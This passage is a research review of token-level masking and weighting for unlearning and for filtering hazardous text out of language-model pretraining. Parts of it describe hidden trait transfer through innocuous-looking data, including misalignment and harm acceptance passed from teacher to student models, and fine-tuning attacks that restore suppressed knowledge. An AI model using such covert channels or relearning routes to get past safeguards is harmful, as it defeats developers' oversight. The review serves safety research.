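Even a perfect ranking is useful only if it improves unlearning. Yüce and colleagues tested this by using the labels from Targeted Information Forgetting as a loss mask, so that training penalised only the labelled tokens. The table gives net scores for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU's 10% split, with a retain loss in every run.

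| Tokens penalised | Plain gradient ascent | With saturation | With the score in the exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally | 24.8 | 41.5 | – |
| Weighted by ATWU's scores | 27.2 | 58.5 | 78.1 |
| Only those with correct labels | 39.5 | 86.2 | 86.2 |

Plain gradient ascent with the correct labels scores 39.5, slightly less than saturation without any selection. Yüce and colleagues conclude that a poor loss makes even perfect labels ineffective. This goes a little too far, because the labels add 15 points to plain gradient ascent, almost as much as switching to saturation does, though they add 45 points when used with saturation.

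Labels and saturation probably help each other because they correct different errors. The labels direct the unlearning loss at "Oslo", whereas without them much of it falls on grammar. Saturation stops the unlearning once the model has forgotten the city. Without saturation, the loss needs a low weight to limit the damage, and the model then forgets too little.

Even a good token ranking like ATWU's guarantees little on its own. With plain gradient ascent, ATWU's token scores raise the net score only two points above the result for all tokens, to 27.2, well below the 39.4 of entropy weighting. With ordinary saturation, the net score is 58.5, slightly below SatImp's 60.7. ATWU beats SatImp only when the token score also enters the exponent, which adds 19.6 points. Its lead therefore depends on the shape of the loss as well as on finding the right tokens.

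Each of these figures comes from a single run on a small model, so differences of two or three points mean little, but the gap between 39.5 and 86.2 is too large to dismiss as noise. Some of the labels' benefit may come from penalising fewer tokens, since the table has no random mask of the same size for comparison. Tuning may also have contributed, as the tuned exponent was 2.14 for weighted gradient ascent and 7 for ATWU. The labels also suit this test unusually well, because they mark the words that answer each question and the test uses the same questions reworded, while documents about making a pathogen don't come with a list of questions someone might ask.

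Yang and colleagues had already combined hand labels with saturation on the 1% split and found a much smaller benefit. With Llama-2-7B, extraction strength on the retain set was 0.41 with the labels alone, 0.39 with saturation alone and 0.43 with both. But their labels had much less influence, because important tokens got a weight of 0.6 and all others still got 0.4.

*Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* shows that combining labels with a fading loss does not always preserve model utility. On the 5% split with Llama-2-7B and no retain loss, NPO reduced utility from 0.76 to 0.11. Restricting NPO to the words ChatGPT had labelled still reduced it to 0.21. The loss on the unlabelled words rose during training even though NPO was not applied to them.

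The paper's own method therefore adds an ordinary training loss on the unlabelled words of the forget set. It also lowers each labelled word's logit instead of its probability, because a probability can fall just because the logits of other words rise, which may distort unrelated predictions. With both changes, utility was 0.67, and forget quality was 0.96, the same as with NPO.

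## Whether knowledge and fluency sit in different tokens

Even with correct labels, unlearning on TOFU removed more than the targeted facts. The loss function may be partly responsible, but the result also depends on whether knowledge and fluency sit in different tokens. Most token weighting relies on this assumption.

The labelling claim is that people can mark the tokens in a text that state the content in question, and that different people would mark mostly the same ones. The training claim is that training on only the marked tokens, or penalising only those tokens, changes what the model knows about that content and nothing else, and that training on all the other tokens leaves that knowledge unchanged.

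Unlearning relies on the first half of the training claim to keep a penalty on "Oslo" from damaging the model's other abilities. Masking hazardous text relies on the second half to keep a model trained on every word except "Oslo" from learning where Mara Veld was born. Either half can fail even when everyone agrees on how to label the tokens.

### How far people can label the tokens

Each occurrence of a word needs its own label, because the same word can be knowledge in one text and irrelevant in another. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, give the example of "virus", which can belong to medicine or to computer security depending on the words around it. They also want the whole phrase "insert the catheter" to count as medical, including "the", although any competent text would have that word there.

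The labelling claim holds fairly well for short answers to known questions, although the two sets of TOFU labels differ on some words. Without a question, it is harder to choose which words matter. In the instruction "warm the flask slowly", the important word may be "slowly" for a reader who already knows the procedure and "flask" for one who doesn't.

### Where alignment tuning changes predictions

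An early argument that knowledge and fluency sit in different tokens came from comparing models before and after alignment tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) used an assistant to answer 1,000 questions, always taking its most likely next token. At each position, the researchers gave the original model the same preceding text and checked how highly it ranked the token the assistant had generated.

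The original model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The tokens it ranked lower were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and "Here", or belonged to refusals and warnings, such as "sorry" and "cannot". The original model would also have chosen most of the words that conveyed the answer, such as "Chihuahua" in a question about dogs. The differences were largest near the start of an answer and shrank as it went on.

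A second experiment supports the view that the knowledge was already in the untuned models. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues gave these models a system prompt and three example answers in an assistant's style. With only this help, strong untuned models matched or beat their tuned versions on a set of 1,000 instructions.

These results show that alignment tuning mostly taught a manner of answering, but they are weaker evidence about whether knowledge and fluency sit in different tokens. The original model always continued text that the assistant had written, so it could build on the assistant's opening words. A single "cannot" adds little to the count of changed positions, but it can decide whether the user gets an answer. The ranking also misses changes in confidence, since a token that rises from a probability of 0.4 to 0.9 may be ranked first both times. Most importantly, the training claim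 is about which tokens' losses changed the predictions, and the comparison shows only where the predictions changed.

### Which tokens in a document teach a fact

Influence functions address that question more directly. They estimate how much a model's answer to a query would change if a given text were added to its training data. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, scaled them up to models with 52 billion parameters. Their estimate is roughly

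influence = qᵀ(G + λI)⁻¹r,

where q is the gradient of the answer's log-probability, r is the gradient of the training text's log-probability, G describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction, and λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. Since r is a sum with one term per token, the influence is too. A token's share estimates what a loss mask on that token alone would remove.

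The researchers compute all the shares at once by shifting the parameters slightly in the direction (G + λI)⁻¹q, which makes the answer more likely, and measuring how much more likely each token of the training text becomes. For the query "Water is composed of", the most influential text was a passage about hydrogen cars that contained the same sentence. The word whose prediction had the most influence was "hydrogen".

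A simpler calculation, which Grosse and colleagues used for most of their illustrations, gave a high score to "of" instead. It assigns the update to the position where the network computes it, which is one token before the predicted word. It also mixes in information from the rest of the text. If the network gathers the meaning of a sentence at the full stop, the full stop gets the high score. A function word with a high score may therefore only mark where the model processed the fact.

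Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, tested how concentrated the evidence for a fact is. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as a function that always returns the same value, so they knew which documents taught each one. They then ranked the documents by influence and measured what share of the true sources ranked at the top. In one test, with 50 documents for each of 50 facts and an equal number of distracting documents, ranking by a simple product of gradients put 1% of the true sources at the top.

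The method did so badly partly because it averaged over whole documents, in which most tokens had nothing to do with the fact. Ordinary loss also hides memorised tokens, since its gradient is

∇(−log p) = (1 − p) · ∇(−log(p / (1 − p))).

If the model has memorised "Oslo" and predicts it with probability 0.99, the factor 1 − p makes the token's ordinary gradient a hundredth of its log-odds gradient. Using only the ten highest-scoring tokens of each document found 30% of the sources, and using log-odds gradients found 35%. Combining the two methods found all of them. On a harder task about rules for sorting objects, ordinary gradients gave the highest scores to the names of the objects, while log-odds gradients gave higher scores to the words that answered the query.

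This is good evidence that a few tokens can contain most of the signal for a fact, but the invented facts had one-word answers, which makes such concentration likely. On another benchmark, Yu, Wang and colleagues removed the highest-ranked documents and retrained the model. Removing the documents ranked highest by log-odds gradients reduced the model's factual accuracy much more, but restricting the score to the top ten tokens changed the drop in accuracy by at most six points in either direction. They did not retrain with single tokens masked, which would have tested the training claim directly.

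The tokens that matter also depend on the query. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026), attribution picked out descriptive phrases such as "centered on the city of Rome" for a factual query and first-person narration for a query about style. Word order matters too. Grosse and colleagues found that a text had almost no influence on a query when its key phrases came in the opposite order. "Oslo is the birthplace of Mara Veld" trains the model to predict her name from the city, so it may do little to help the model name the city when asked where she was born. A labeller would probably mark "Oslo" both there and in "Mara Veld was born in Oslo", although only the second sentence trains the model to produce "Oslo" after her name.

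The estimates are uncertain. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests, partly because a change in parameters need not produce a matching change in behaviour. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reports that the calculation used by Grosse and colleagues sometimes gave different results when repeated with the same settings.

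### Facts that other words give away

Suppose a developer masks "Oslo" wherever a text names it as Mara Veld's birthplace. Another sentence may still say that she was born in the capital of Norway. A list of city names would miss that sentence, but a labeller could catch it because its meaning is clear.

Scattered hints are harder to detect. One text might say that Mara Veld's birthplace hosted the 1952 Winter Olympics, another that it lies at the head of a fjord, and a third that it has a museum devoted to Edvard Munch. The model already associates all three with Oslo. The loss on each hint falls if the model treats her birthplace as Oslo, so the combined gradients can teach it the masked fact even though no single text states it.

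Treutlein and colleagues studied this kind of inference in 2024. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) describe it as inferring a hidden fact during training from indirect observations alone. According to later research they cite, models often store such a fact in a form close to a steering vector, a fixed vector that shifts the network's hidden states in the same direction for any text. The shift can affect answers to questions that look nothing like the training data.

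This counts against the second half of the training claim, but masking can still be useful. Someone who suspects the connection can still find the hints, and a model needs to see enough of them to favour Oslo over other cities. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their own labels have this limitation, since some data can improve a capability without containing knowledge of the subject. Small gaps in a filter also matter. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents.

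### A preference passed on through numbers

In the examples so far, a person could at least explain afterwards why a word helped to teach the fact. Cloud and colleagues described a case in 2025 where this seems impossible. They called it subliminal learning, and Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

1. A system prompt tells a model, the teacher, that it loves cats.
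2. The teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. The researchers discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining lists without the system prompt.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student often names cats far more than before. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, note that the effect also occurs with code and written reasoning, though mainly when the teacher and student start as the same model.

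A student trained on a teacher's number lists can pick up a dangerous trait or a skill. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a student on number lists from a misaligned teacher, and the student gave misaligned answers 29.55% of the time. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a teacher trained on school mathematics problems. Students trained only on its number lists improved on two mathematics benchmarks, while students trained on shuffled lists improved less.

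*Beyond Owls* (2026) goes further and transfers an arbitrary function, computed by a small network with random weights. The students trained on ordinary answers, from which a filter had removed every token containing a digit. They learned from the teacher's probabilities for its most likely next tokens, which give a student more information than the written text alone, and the main result is for the random network with the strongest transfer. Even so, someone labelling tokens by meaning would not connect those answers with the function.

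### Masking the divergence tokens

The number lists have no visible connection with cats, but Schrodi and colleagues found in 2025 that a small share of the tokens carries most of the signal. They called these divergence tokens, which are positions where teachers with different biases would predict different next tokens. After "412, 533", for example, a teacher biased toward cats might continue with 654 where one biased toward owls would write 701. Both write the same commas, so the commas don't distinguish them.

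Masking the divergence tokens during the student's training eliminated the transfer, according to Nief and colleagues' summary, or largely suppressed it, according to Tang and Yen (2026) in *Imprinting*. Subliminal learning therefore refutes the idea that a token's meaning determines what a model learns from it, but supports the idea that a model learns mostly from a few tokens.

Tang and Yen repeated the test with more ordinary text. They trained two copies of a 32-billion-parameter model on 22 short scenarios, making one more likely to accept harm to people and the other less likely. Both copies then answered the same science and reasoning questions, and student models from other families were each trained on one copy's correct answers. On ManagerBench, which makes a model choose between its task and avoiding a stated risk to people, the students' choices shifted towards those of the copy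 they had learned from.

About 2% of the tokens in the answers were divergence tokens, and many of these were ordinary words. The word "how" was a divergence token 35% of the time in the harm-accepting teacher's answers and never in the other teacher's. The next table shows how often (%) the students avoided harm when the training loss left out the divergence tokens or the same number of random tokens.

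| Student | Masked positions | Harm-avoiding teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 58.7 | 31.0 | 27.7 |
| | Random | 58.1 | 31.0 | 27.1 |
| | Divergence | 51.3 | 31.7 | 19.6 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | None | 51.5 | 28.1 | 23.5 |
| | Random | 53.6 | 27.5 | 26.1 |
| | Divergence | 46.3 | 36.8 | 9.5 |

Masking the divergence tokens removed 59% of the gap for Granite and 29% for Qwen. Random masks removed almost none, so the effect came from the choice of tokens. Accuracy on held-out questions did not change significantly.

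The mask worked as a defence against a bad teacher only for Granite, which the size of the gap doesn't show. Students of the unmodified teacher avoided harm 45.6% of the time for Qwen and 44.7% for Granite. The mask moved Granite's harm-accepting student about halfway back to that level but left Qwen's almost unchanged. Qwen's gap shrank because the other student became less careful.

Rewriting the answers did not reliably help either. Tang and Yen had each of three models paraphrase the teachers' answers, and the gap remained in every combination of rewriter and student. After one model paraphrased the answers, 63% to 66% of the words from the original divergence positions were still divergence tokens. In another test, the students wrote their own answers and the teachers only scored them. Students scored by the harm-accepting teacher still avoided harm 7 to 9 points less often than those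 scored by the harm-avoiding teacher, so the attitude can transfer without any text from the teacher.

### Masking the name of the trait

Another kind of mask removes vocabulary items from the loss instead of positions. A student can train to match the teacher's probabilities for many possible next tokens, which may include an animal's name even when the teacher never writes it. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) removed 43 spellings of animal names from this loss while a small model learned a preference for bears from its teacher. Transfer of the preference dropped sharply but stayed above the baseline.

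*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) also kept the trait's own token out of the loss, and the student still learned to favour it. This happened because the output layer represents related tokens in similar ways, so training that changes the probability of one also changes the probabilities of the others. In the earlier example, training towards "1907" made neighbouring years more likely for the same reason. Masking every occurrence of a word can therefore fail to stop a model from learning to favour it.

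### Why unrelated tokens can teach the same thing

Blank and colleagues explain subliminal learning with a steering vector. The prompt about cats shifts the teacher's hidden states in a nearly constant direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. To predict those numbers, the student learns a similar shift, which also changes what it says about animals. When the researchers undid the student's shift in that direction, more than half of the trait disappeared. When they removed the vector from the teacher before it wrote the numbers, the students learned almost nothing about the trait.

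The connection between the numbers and the animal seems to be largely accidental. When Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to the weights of both teacher and student, the transfer became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another. The noise should have weakened the transfer if the teacher's numbers came from learned associations with cats. Accidental connections differ from model to model, which would explain why the effect usually occurs only when teacher and student share a starting point. The transfer between model families in Tang and Yen's experiment probably depends more on word choices that have similar meanings in both models.

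In terms of the ideal token weight discussed at the start, a number's gradient can have a small positive inner product with the gradient of "cat". One example has little effect, but thousands add up because their gradients point the same way. Dong and colleagues tested 16 animals and counted how often the intended animal gained more than any alternative. The count rose from 2 with 1,000 examples to 14 with 40,000. A check on a small sample of the training data could therefore miss the effect.

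Nief and colleagues found this result only with LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the weights and leaves the original weights fixed. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and it usually weakened or vanished when the system prompt differed between training and testing. One student model named wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt from its training and 12.9% without one, compared with 8.9% before training. Blank and colleagues also found subliminal learning only under low-rank training such as LoRA. Subliminal learning is a clear counterexample to the training claim, but it doesn't show that models regularly learn hidden facts from ordinary words in every kind of training.

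### Meaning, predictability and training effect

A token can count as carrying knowledge because of what it means, how well the model predicts it, or what training on it does. Before the model has learned the fact in "Mara Veld was born in Oslo", the token "Oslo" usually qualifies in all three ways, because it names the birthplace, the model predicts it badly, and training on it teaches the model the answer.

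In other cases, a token's predictability doesn't show whether it carries knowledge. A random archive number is hard to predict but teaches nothing about her, while "Oslo" still states the fact after the model has memorised it. The number 654 in a list from a teacher model that favours cats has nothing to do with cats, yet training on it can make the student favour them too. Finding divergence tokens requires comparing two teachers that differ in the trait, so unpredictability alone doesn't identify them. A developer who doesn't know which trait to look for has no obvious pair to compare.

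Developers want to control what the model learns, so only the training effect fits the purpose in all these cases. A word's training effect depends on the model, the training method, the other texts in the data and the behaviour measured afterwards. Meaning is the most practical substitute when texts state their facts openly, as TOFU's answers do, and labels based on meaning greatly improved unlearning on TOFU. Predictability takes less compute to measure but changes as the model learns.

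Neither substitute can show that a mask has worked. Showing that requires comparing the mask with a random one and asking the model questions that approach the fact indirectly. For Mara Veld, the questions should include where she was born, which country she comes from, and which city's museums she would have known as a child.

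## Masking hazardous text during training

Unlearning starts from a model that already has the hazardous knowledge, and a little fine-tuning may bring back what unlearning suppressed. This risk matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. If a mask excludes hazardous tokens from the loss from the start of training, the model is never trained to predict them, and an attacker has less to restore.

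Most of the evidence comes from pretraining and from continued pretraining, in which a partly trained model keeps learning from general text. It may not carry over to fine-tuning, because by then a model has often learned the hazardous material. Rathi and Radford found that filtering was about ten times less effective when it began 40% of the way through pretraining than when it began at the start.

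### Labelling the medical tokens

Rathi and Radford could only train models too small to have dangerous skills, so they used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. They wanted the models to lose medical knowledge and keep everything else, including closely related knowledge of biology. They counted symptoms, treatments, human physiology and disease as medicine, but not public health, psychology or non-medical genetics.

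The labels come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a language model's hidden state as a combination of a few features from a long list. Each feature tends to be active on one kind of text. Rathi and Radford used an autoencoder with about 16,000 features, built for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. One assistant model described each feature, and another judged whether the description was medical. They dropped features whose descriptions fitted poorly, which left 600.

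A token counts as medical if at least two of these features are four or more standard deviations above their average. One feature isn't enough, because a general health feature may also respond to biochemistry. The procedure then labels a token medical if it is next to a medical token and any of the 600 features is active on it, and repeats this step until no more labels change. For example, the label can extend from "catheter" to the words "insert the" before it.

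Running a 9-billion-parameter model over an entire pretraining corpus would take too much compute, so Rathi and Radford trained a small classifier to predict the autoencoder's labels. It combines the hidden states of two 224-million-parameter language models, one processing text left to right and the other right to left, because later words can clarify what an earlier one means. On web text the classifier reached an F1 score of 0.894, compared with 0.812 for ModernBERT-large, a general-purpose model of similar size. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged tokens that are medical, and recall, the share of medical tokens that are flagged. These F1 scores measure agreement with the autoencoder's labels, so they don't show whether training on a flagged token would give a model any medical knowledge.

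The classifier's output shows why selecting whole documents is imprecise. Only about 23% of the documents had no medical tokens. A separate document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical.

### Masking the loss or replacing the token

Rathi and Radford used the labels in two ways. The first masked the loss on the medical tokens. The second, which they call removal, also replaced each of these tokens with a placeholder, so the model never read them.

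Suppose "Oslo" is the hazardous word in "Mara Veld was born in Oslo, and her family lived by the fjord". With masking, the model is never trained to predict "Oslo", but the word is still in its input when it predicts "fjord", so it can learn how the city relates to the words that follow. Removal replaces "Oslo" in the input with a placeholder.

A token can influence training considerably by serving as context for later tokens. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, replaced about a tenth of the training tokens with wrong but plausible words. Masking the loss on exactly the altered tokens repaired none of the damage to the model. Adding an input signal that marked these tokens as unreliable repaired about 40% of it. The experiment tested wrong words rather than hazardous facts, but it shows that a loss mask controls only part of a token's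 effect on training.

Removal could also strengthen the kind of hint from which a model can infer Mara Veld's birthplace. When "Oslo" is hidden, the model can't use it to predict "fjord" and has to rely on what it knows about her. The risk is smaller if the labels also cover the hints. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, however, removal suppressed medical capability more than masking did.

### How much medicine the models lost

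Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. They measured the effect of filtering as a compute slowdown, which is the compute used to train a filtered model divided by the compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest models, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold with token removal and about 30-fold with document filtering.

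These ratios can be converted to model sizes. The training set grew in proportion to the number of parameters, so compute grew roughly with the square of the parameter count. By that rule, the 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with document filtering predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters. With token removal, it did about as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million. No model in the series was that small, so the figure of 7,000 probably depends on extrapolating the trend for unfiltered models.

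The slowdown grew with model size for both kinds of filtering. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found a similar trend after excluding viral proteins from the training data of models with 35 million to 3 billion parameters. Larger models tended to lose more of their ability on viral proteins, and none lost ability on other proteins.

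Loss on medical text is biased in favor of a method that masks the loss on medical tokens, so Rathi and Radford also tested their largest models on exam questions. All the filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, MedMCQA and MedQA-USMLE. Token filtering lowered scores more than document filtering did on MedQA-USMLE and on the medical part of MMLU.

The models also answered health questions that people often type into search engines, and another language model judged the answers. Token filtering reduced correct answers tenfold relative to the unfiltered model according to the paper's main text, and up to twentyfold according to a figure caption. The sample answers make the decline clear. When asked how adults get botulism, the model trained with loss masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid,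 it defined a cold as a temperature below 0°C.

Performance fell slightly in biology but not in other subjects. To compare token filtering fairly with document filtering, Rathi and Radford varied the share of tokens they filtered from 3% to 50% in models with 521 million parameters. At the same loss on medical text, models trained with token filtering were always better at biology than those trained with document filtering.

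Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, later trained their own models with token removal and found more damage to biology. In models with about a billion parameters, token removal raised the loss on correct answers to biology questions by 1.01, compared with 0.44 for document filtering. It also removed more medicine, raising the loss on medical answers by 3.04, compared with 1.27. With both methods, the loss rose about a third as much on biology as on medicine. These results don't contradict Rathi and Radford, who compared the methods at equal medical loss, but they show that strongly suppressing one subject can noticeably damage a related one.

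### Errors in the labels

Real hazards are harder to label than medicine, so Rathi and Radford tested how labeling errors affect filtering. They flipped a random share of the classifier's labels, so that some medical tokens stayed in the training data and some harmless ones dropped out. Even a few added errors made filtering much less effective, though further errors mattered less as they accumulated. Their best classifier already disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on 11% of tokens.

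A developer with a poor classifier can lower its threshold so that it flags more text. The filter then catches almost all the hazardous tokens but also removes much harmless text. Rathi and Radford found that this works if the model is large enough to learn the harmless subjects from the remaining text, though performance falls somewhat everywhere.

Coarse labels can also be enough to train a token classifier. In one test, a language model labelled whole sentences or documents, and each token took the label of its sentence or document. A classifier trained on these labels was only slightly worse at picking out single tokens. In another test, a large token classifier trained on labels from a much weaker one outperformed it, while document classifiers did not improve in this way. These results are encouraging for hazardous subjects, where a sparse autoencoder may have no suitable features.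 However, the label errors in all these tests were either random or came from a weaker classifier, and they may not resemble the errors of an expert who overlooks an entire route to a weapon.

### How quickly fine-tuning restores the knowledge

Rathi and Radford tested how well the protection lasts by fine-tuning their models on PubMed, a collection of medical papers. They counted how many training tokens each model needed to predict new PubMed text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. For comparison, they attacked a model unlearned with RMU, which pushes hidden states on forget-set texts towards a random vector.

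In models with 1.8 billion parameters, undoing RMU took 13 times fewer tokens than undoing token removal, 3 times fewer than loss masking and 1.5 times fewer than document filtering. RMU had seemed the strongest method before the attack, with a loss on medical text about three times that of token removal, but it lost most of this advantage within a couple of training steps.

Other research supports this. Glarou and Jaggi cite several studies in which a little fine-tuning restored what unlearning had suppressed, and according to the protein study, strict filtering takes orders of magnitude more compute to undo than changes made after pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi's own results are more modest. The table shows how many million PubMed tokens each of their models needed to match a model trained on unfiltered data. The last column is their own method, suppression during pretraining. They applied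 RMU to models already trained on filtered documents, which makes it a stronger baseline.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token removal | Filtering, then RMU | Suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

Token removal again outlasted document filtering. The gap was widest for the largest model, at a factor of 2.2, whereas Rathi and Radford's ratios imply a factor of almost nine at 1.8 billion parameters. Model size may explain part of the difference between the studies, which also used different optimisers and filtered different amounts of text.

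The amounts in the table are small. Each attack step used about 41,000 tokens, so the largest token-removal model caught up after roughly six steps. But catching up on PubMed text did not restore all the medical knowledge. At 521 million parameters, token removal had raised the loss on correct answers to medical questions by 2.64. When the model's PubMed loss matched the unfiltered model's, the loss on those answers was still 2.34 higher. With RMU, it fell from 5.35 to 1.63 over the same stage of the attack.

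The token-removal model had apparently relearned the style of medical papers, but not most of the facts needed to answer the questions. Most tokens in any text are easy to predict, so a model can match another's average loss without matching its knowledge. This may help explain why other estimates of the fine-tuning needed to undo a filter are so much larger. The protein study cites work on dual-use questions in which it took up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens.

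Glarou and Jaggi's suppression adds a penalty to document filtering. After every 50 ordinary pretraining steps, the model takes one step of gradient ascent on the most strongly medical documents, which the filter has removed from its normal training data. Earlier tests of unlearning found that gradient ascent needs a weight that shrinks as a token becomes unlikely. Here, however, unweighted gradient ascent gave the best trade-off among seven losses, including one that stopped penalizing a token once its probability fell to that of a uniform guess. The ordinary steps in between probably repair the damage to the model's other abilities. At 521 million parameters, a model suppressed during pretraining needed 13.5 times as much fine-tuning as one trained with filtering alone, while a model that underwent gradient ascent after pretraining needed only 1.06 times as much.

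There is much less evidence on whether choosing tokens makes unlearning last longer. Wu and Zhou did not run a relearning test on TokenUnlearn. In the nearest comparison, Glarou and Jaggi restricted their suppression steps to medical tokens, using their smallest model. The attack then took 2.4 or 2.9 times as many tokens as with filtering alone, depending on the mask, compared with 3.05 times when they penalised whole documents. Restricting the penalty to medical tokens therefore made the model slightly easier to attack, though about 70% of the tokens in those documents were medical anyway. They also applied the penalties during pretraining, so the result doesn't settle how well a token-selective penalty resists relearning when a developer applies it to a finished model.

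### Masking private data

Private data give a simpler test of masking, because a password or account number has no paraphrases and nobody can work it out from hints. Kosireddy and Lucas (2025) found in *Empirical Evaluation of Loss Masking to Selectively Prevent Memorization* that loss masks were highly effective at keeping a small language model from memorising sensitive text. Yuan and colleagues cite later work by Kosireddy and Lucas in which the model's hidden states still encoded which token the mask had covered. This is expected, because the model still reads that token as context.

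*Surprise Masking* (Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, masks text without labels. A public reference model scores how surprising each short run of tokens is, and training leaves out the loss on the highest-scoring runs. The researchers fine-tuned a 20-billion-parameter model on conversations about code that contained a hundred invented secrets, each repeated a hundred times. They then prompted the model with about three quarters of each secret and sampled 128 completions for each. The model recovered 66% of the secrets after ordinary training and 2% after training with the strictest mask, which left its coding performance intact. Random masks of the same size left recovery at 66% to 80%, so the reduction depended on which tokens were masked.

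The method works better for masking secrets than hazardous knowledge. If a reference model gave "Oslo" a probability of only 0.02 as Mara Veld's birthplace, the method would flag the word and mask it. But much hazardous knowledge comes from published science, which a good reference model has already learned. The method wouldn't flag that text, so a hazard filter needs labels based on the subject of the text.

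Rathi and Radford write that most leading AI companies already filter their pretraining data in some basic way. Researchers at two of them, Anthropic (where Rathi works) and OpenAI, have now studied token-level masking. Both studies are experiments, and neither is evidence that the companies train their released models this way.

### Recognising toxic text without writing it

Filtering hazardous text out of training data can leave a model unable to recognise the material it should refuse or report. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, tried to avoid this with a method called SLUNG, which keeps risky tokens in the context but never trains the model to produce them. The model still has to make sense of those tokens to predict the harmless words that follow.

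One version of SLUNG masks the loss on risky tokens. The other penalises them with an unlikelihood loss, −log(1 − p), where p is the token's probability. This loss pushes the token's logit down with a strength equal to p, so the push weakens as the token becomes less likely. With gradient ascent, the push gets stronger as the token becomes less likely.

Wang and colleagues tested both versions on OLMo 1B, an open model whose training data had been filtered for toxic text. They took a checkpoint from near the end of pretraining and repeated training on the last 4 billion tokens, replacing about 5% of the text with Reddit posts that had failed the original toxicity filter. A classifier scored every sentence in these posts. The masked version left out the loss on all sentences that were definitely or possibly toxic. The unlikelihood version penalised only the definitely toxic sentences, because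 penalising the possibly toxic ones had made the model slightly worse.

To measure recognition, the researchers trained a linear classifier on each model's hidden states to separate toxic comments from harmless ones. Models trained with either version of SLUNG recognised toxic text better, and wrote less of it, than a model trained normally on all the Reddit posts. The original OLMo produced the least toxic writing but was the worst at recognising toxic text. Training on only the harmless Reddit sentences did not improve recognition, so the benefit came from exposure to the toxic ones. The pattern held after instruction tuning.

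Masking had fewer side effects than penalising. On harmless Reddit text, perplexity was 17.1 for the masked version and 17.9 for the version trained with the unlikelihood penalty. The penalty had apparently also discouraged ordinary language that resembles the toxic posts.

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo on TOFU's answers about invented authors and treated the authors' names as the risky tokens. They then asked the models questions about these authors.

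| Training | Answers containing a name (%) | Fully correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5 | 3.5 |
| All tokens | 34.3 | 28.2 |
| Names masked | 4.1 | 20.8 |
| Names penalised | 1.5 | 22.3 |

With the names masked, the model avoided them by writing "she" or "he" or by leaving out the subject. Even so, 44% of its answers contained some correct information that was not in the question, compared with 51% after training on all tokens. Wang and colleagues wanted this result because they had in mind copyrighted text that a model may learn from but should not reproduce. It would be a problem for hazardous knowledge, because a mask that covers only the name of a pathogen would still let the model learn everything the text says about it. The mask has to cover the words that state the dangerous facts, as Rathi and Radford tried to do for medicine with their labels.

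### Refusing questions about a filtered subject

SLUNG's results suggest that a model has to read risky text to recognise it. Rathi and Radford found almost the opposite when they fine-tuned their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests. On new examples of both, the model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The loss-masking model refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered one. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

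The two findings concern different kinds of recognition. Rathi and Radford suggest that their models only had to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. A model that has never read medical terms can refuse because the terms are unfamiliar. This doesn't work for toxic text, which mostly consists of common words in a hostile arrangement, because a model can learn to recognize that arrangement only by reading examples.

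Unfamiliarity is an imprecise signal, however. Rathi and Radford's filtered models could separate medical text from other text almost as well as the unfiltered models, but they struggled to distinguish neurology from infectious disease. A developer may want a model to explain how vaccines work but refuse to explain how to make a virus more contagious. If all of virology were equally unfamiliar to the model, it would have trouble telling these requests apart. A developer filtering real hazards would therefore have to use a narrower filter than the one for medicine or accept refusals across the whole field.

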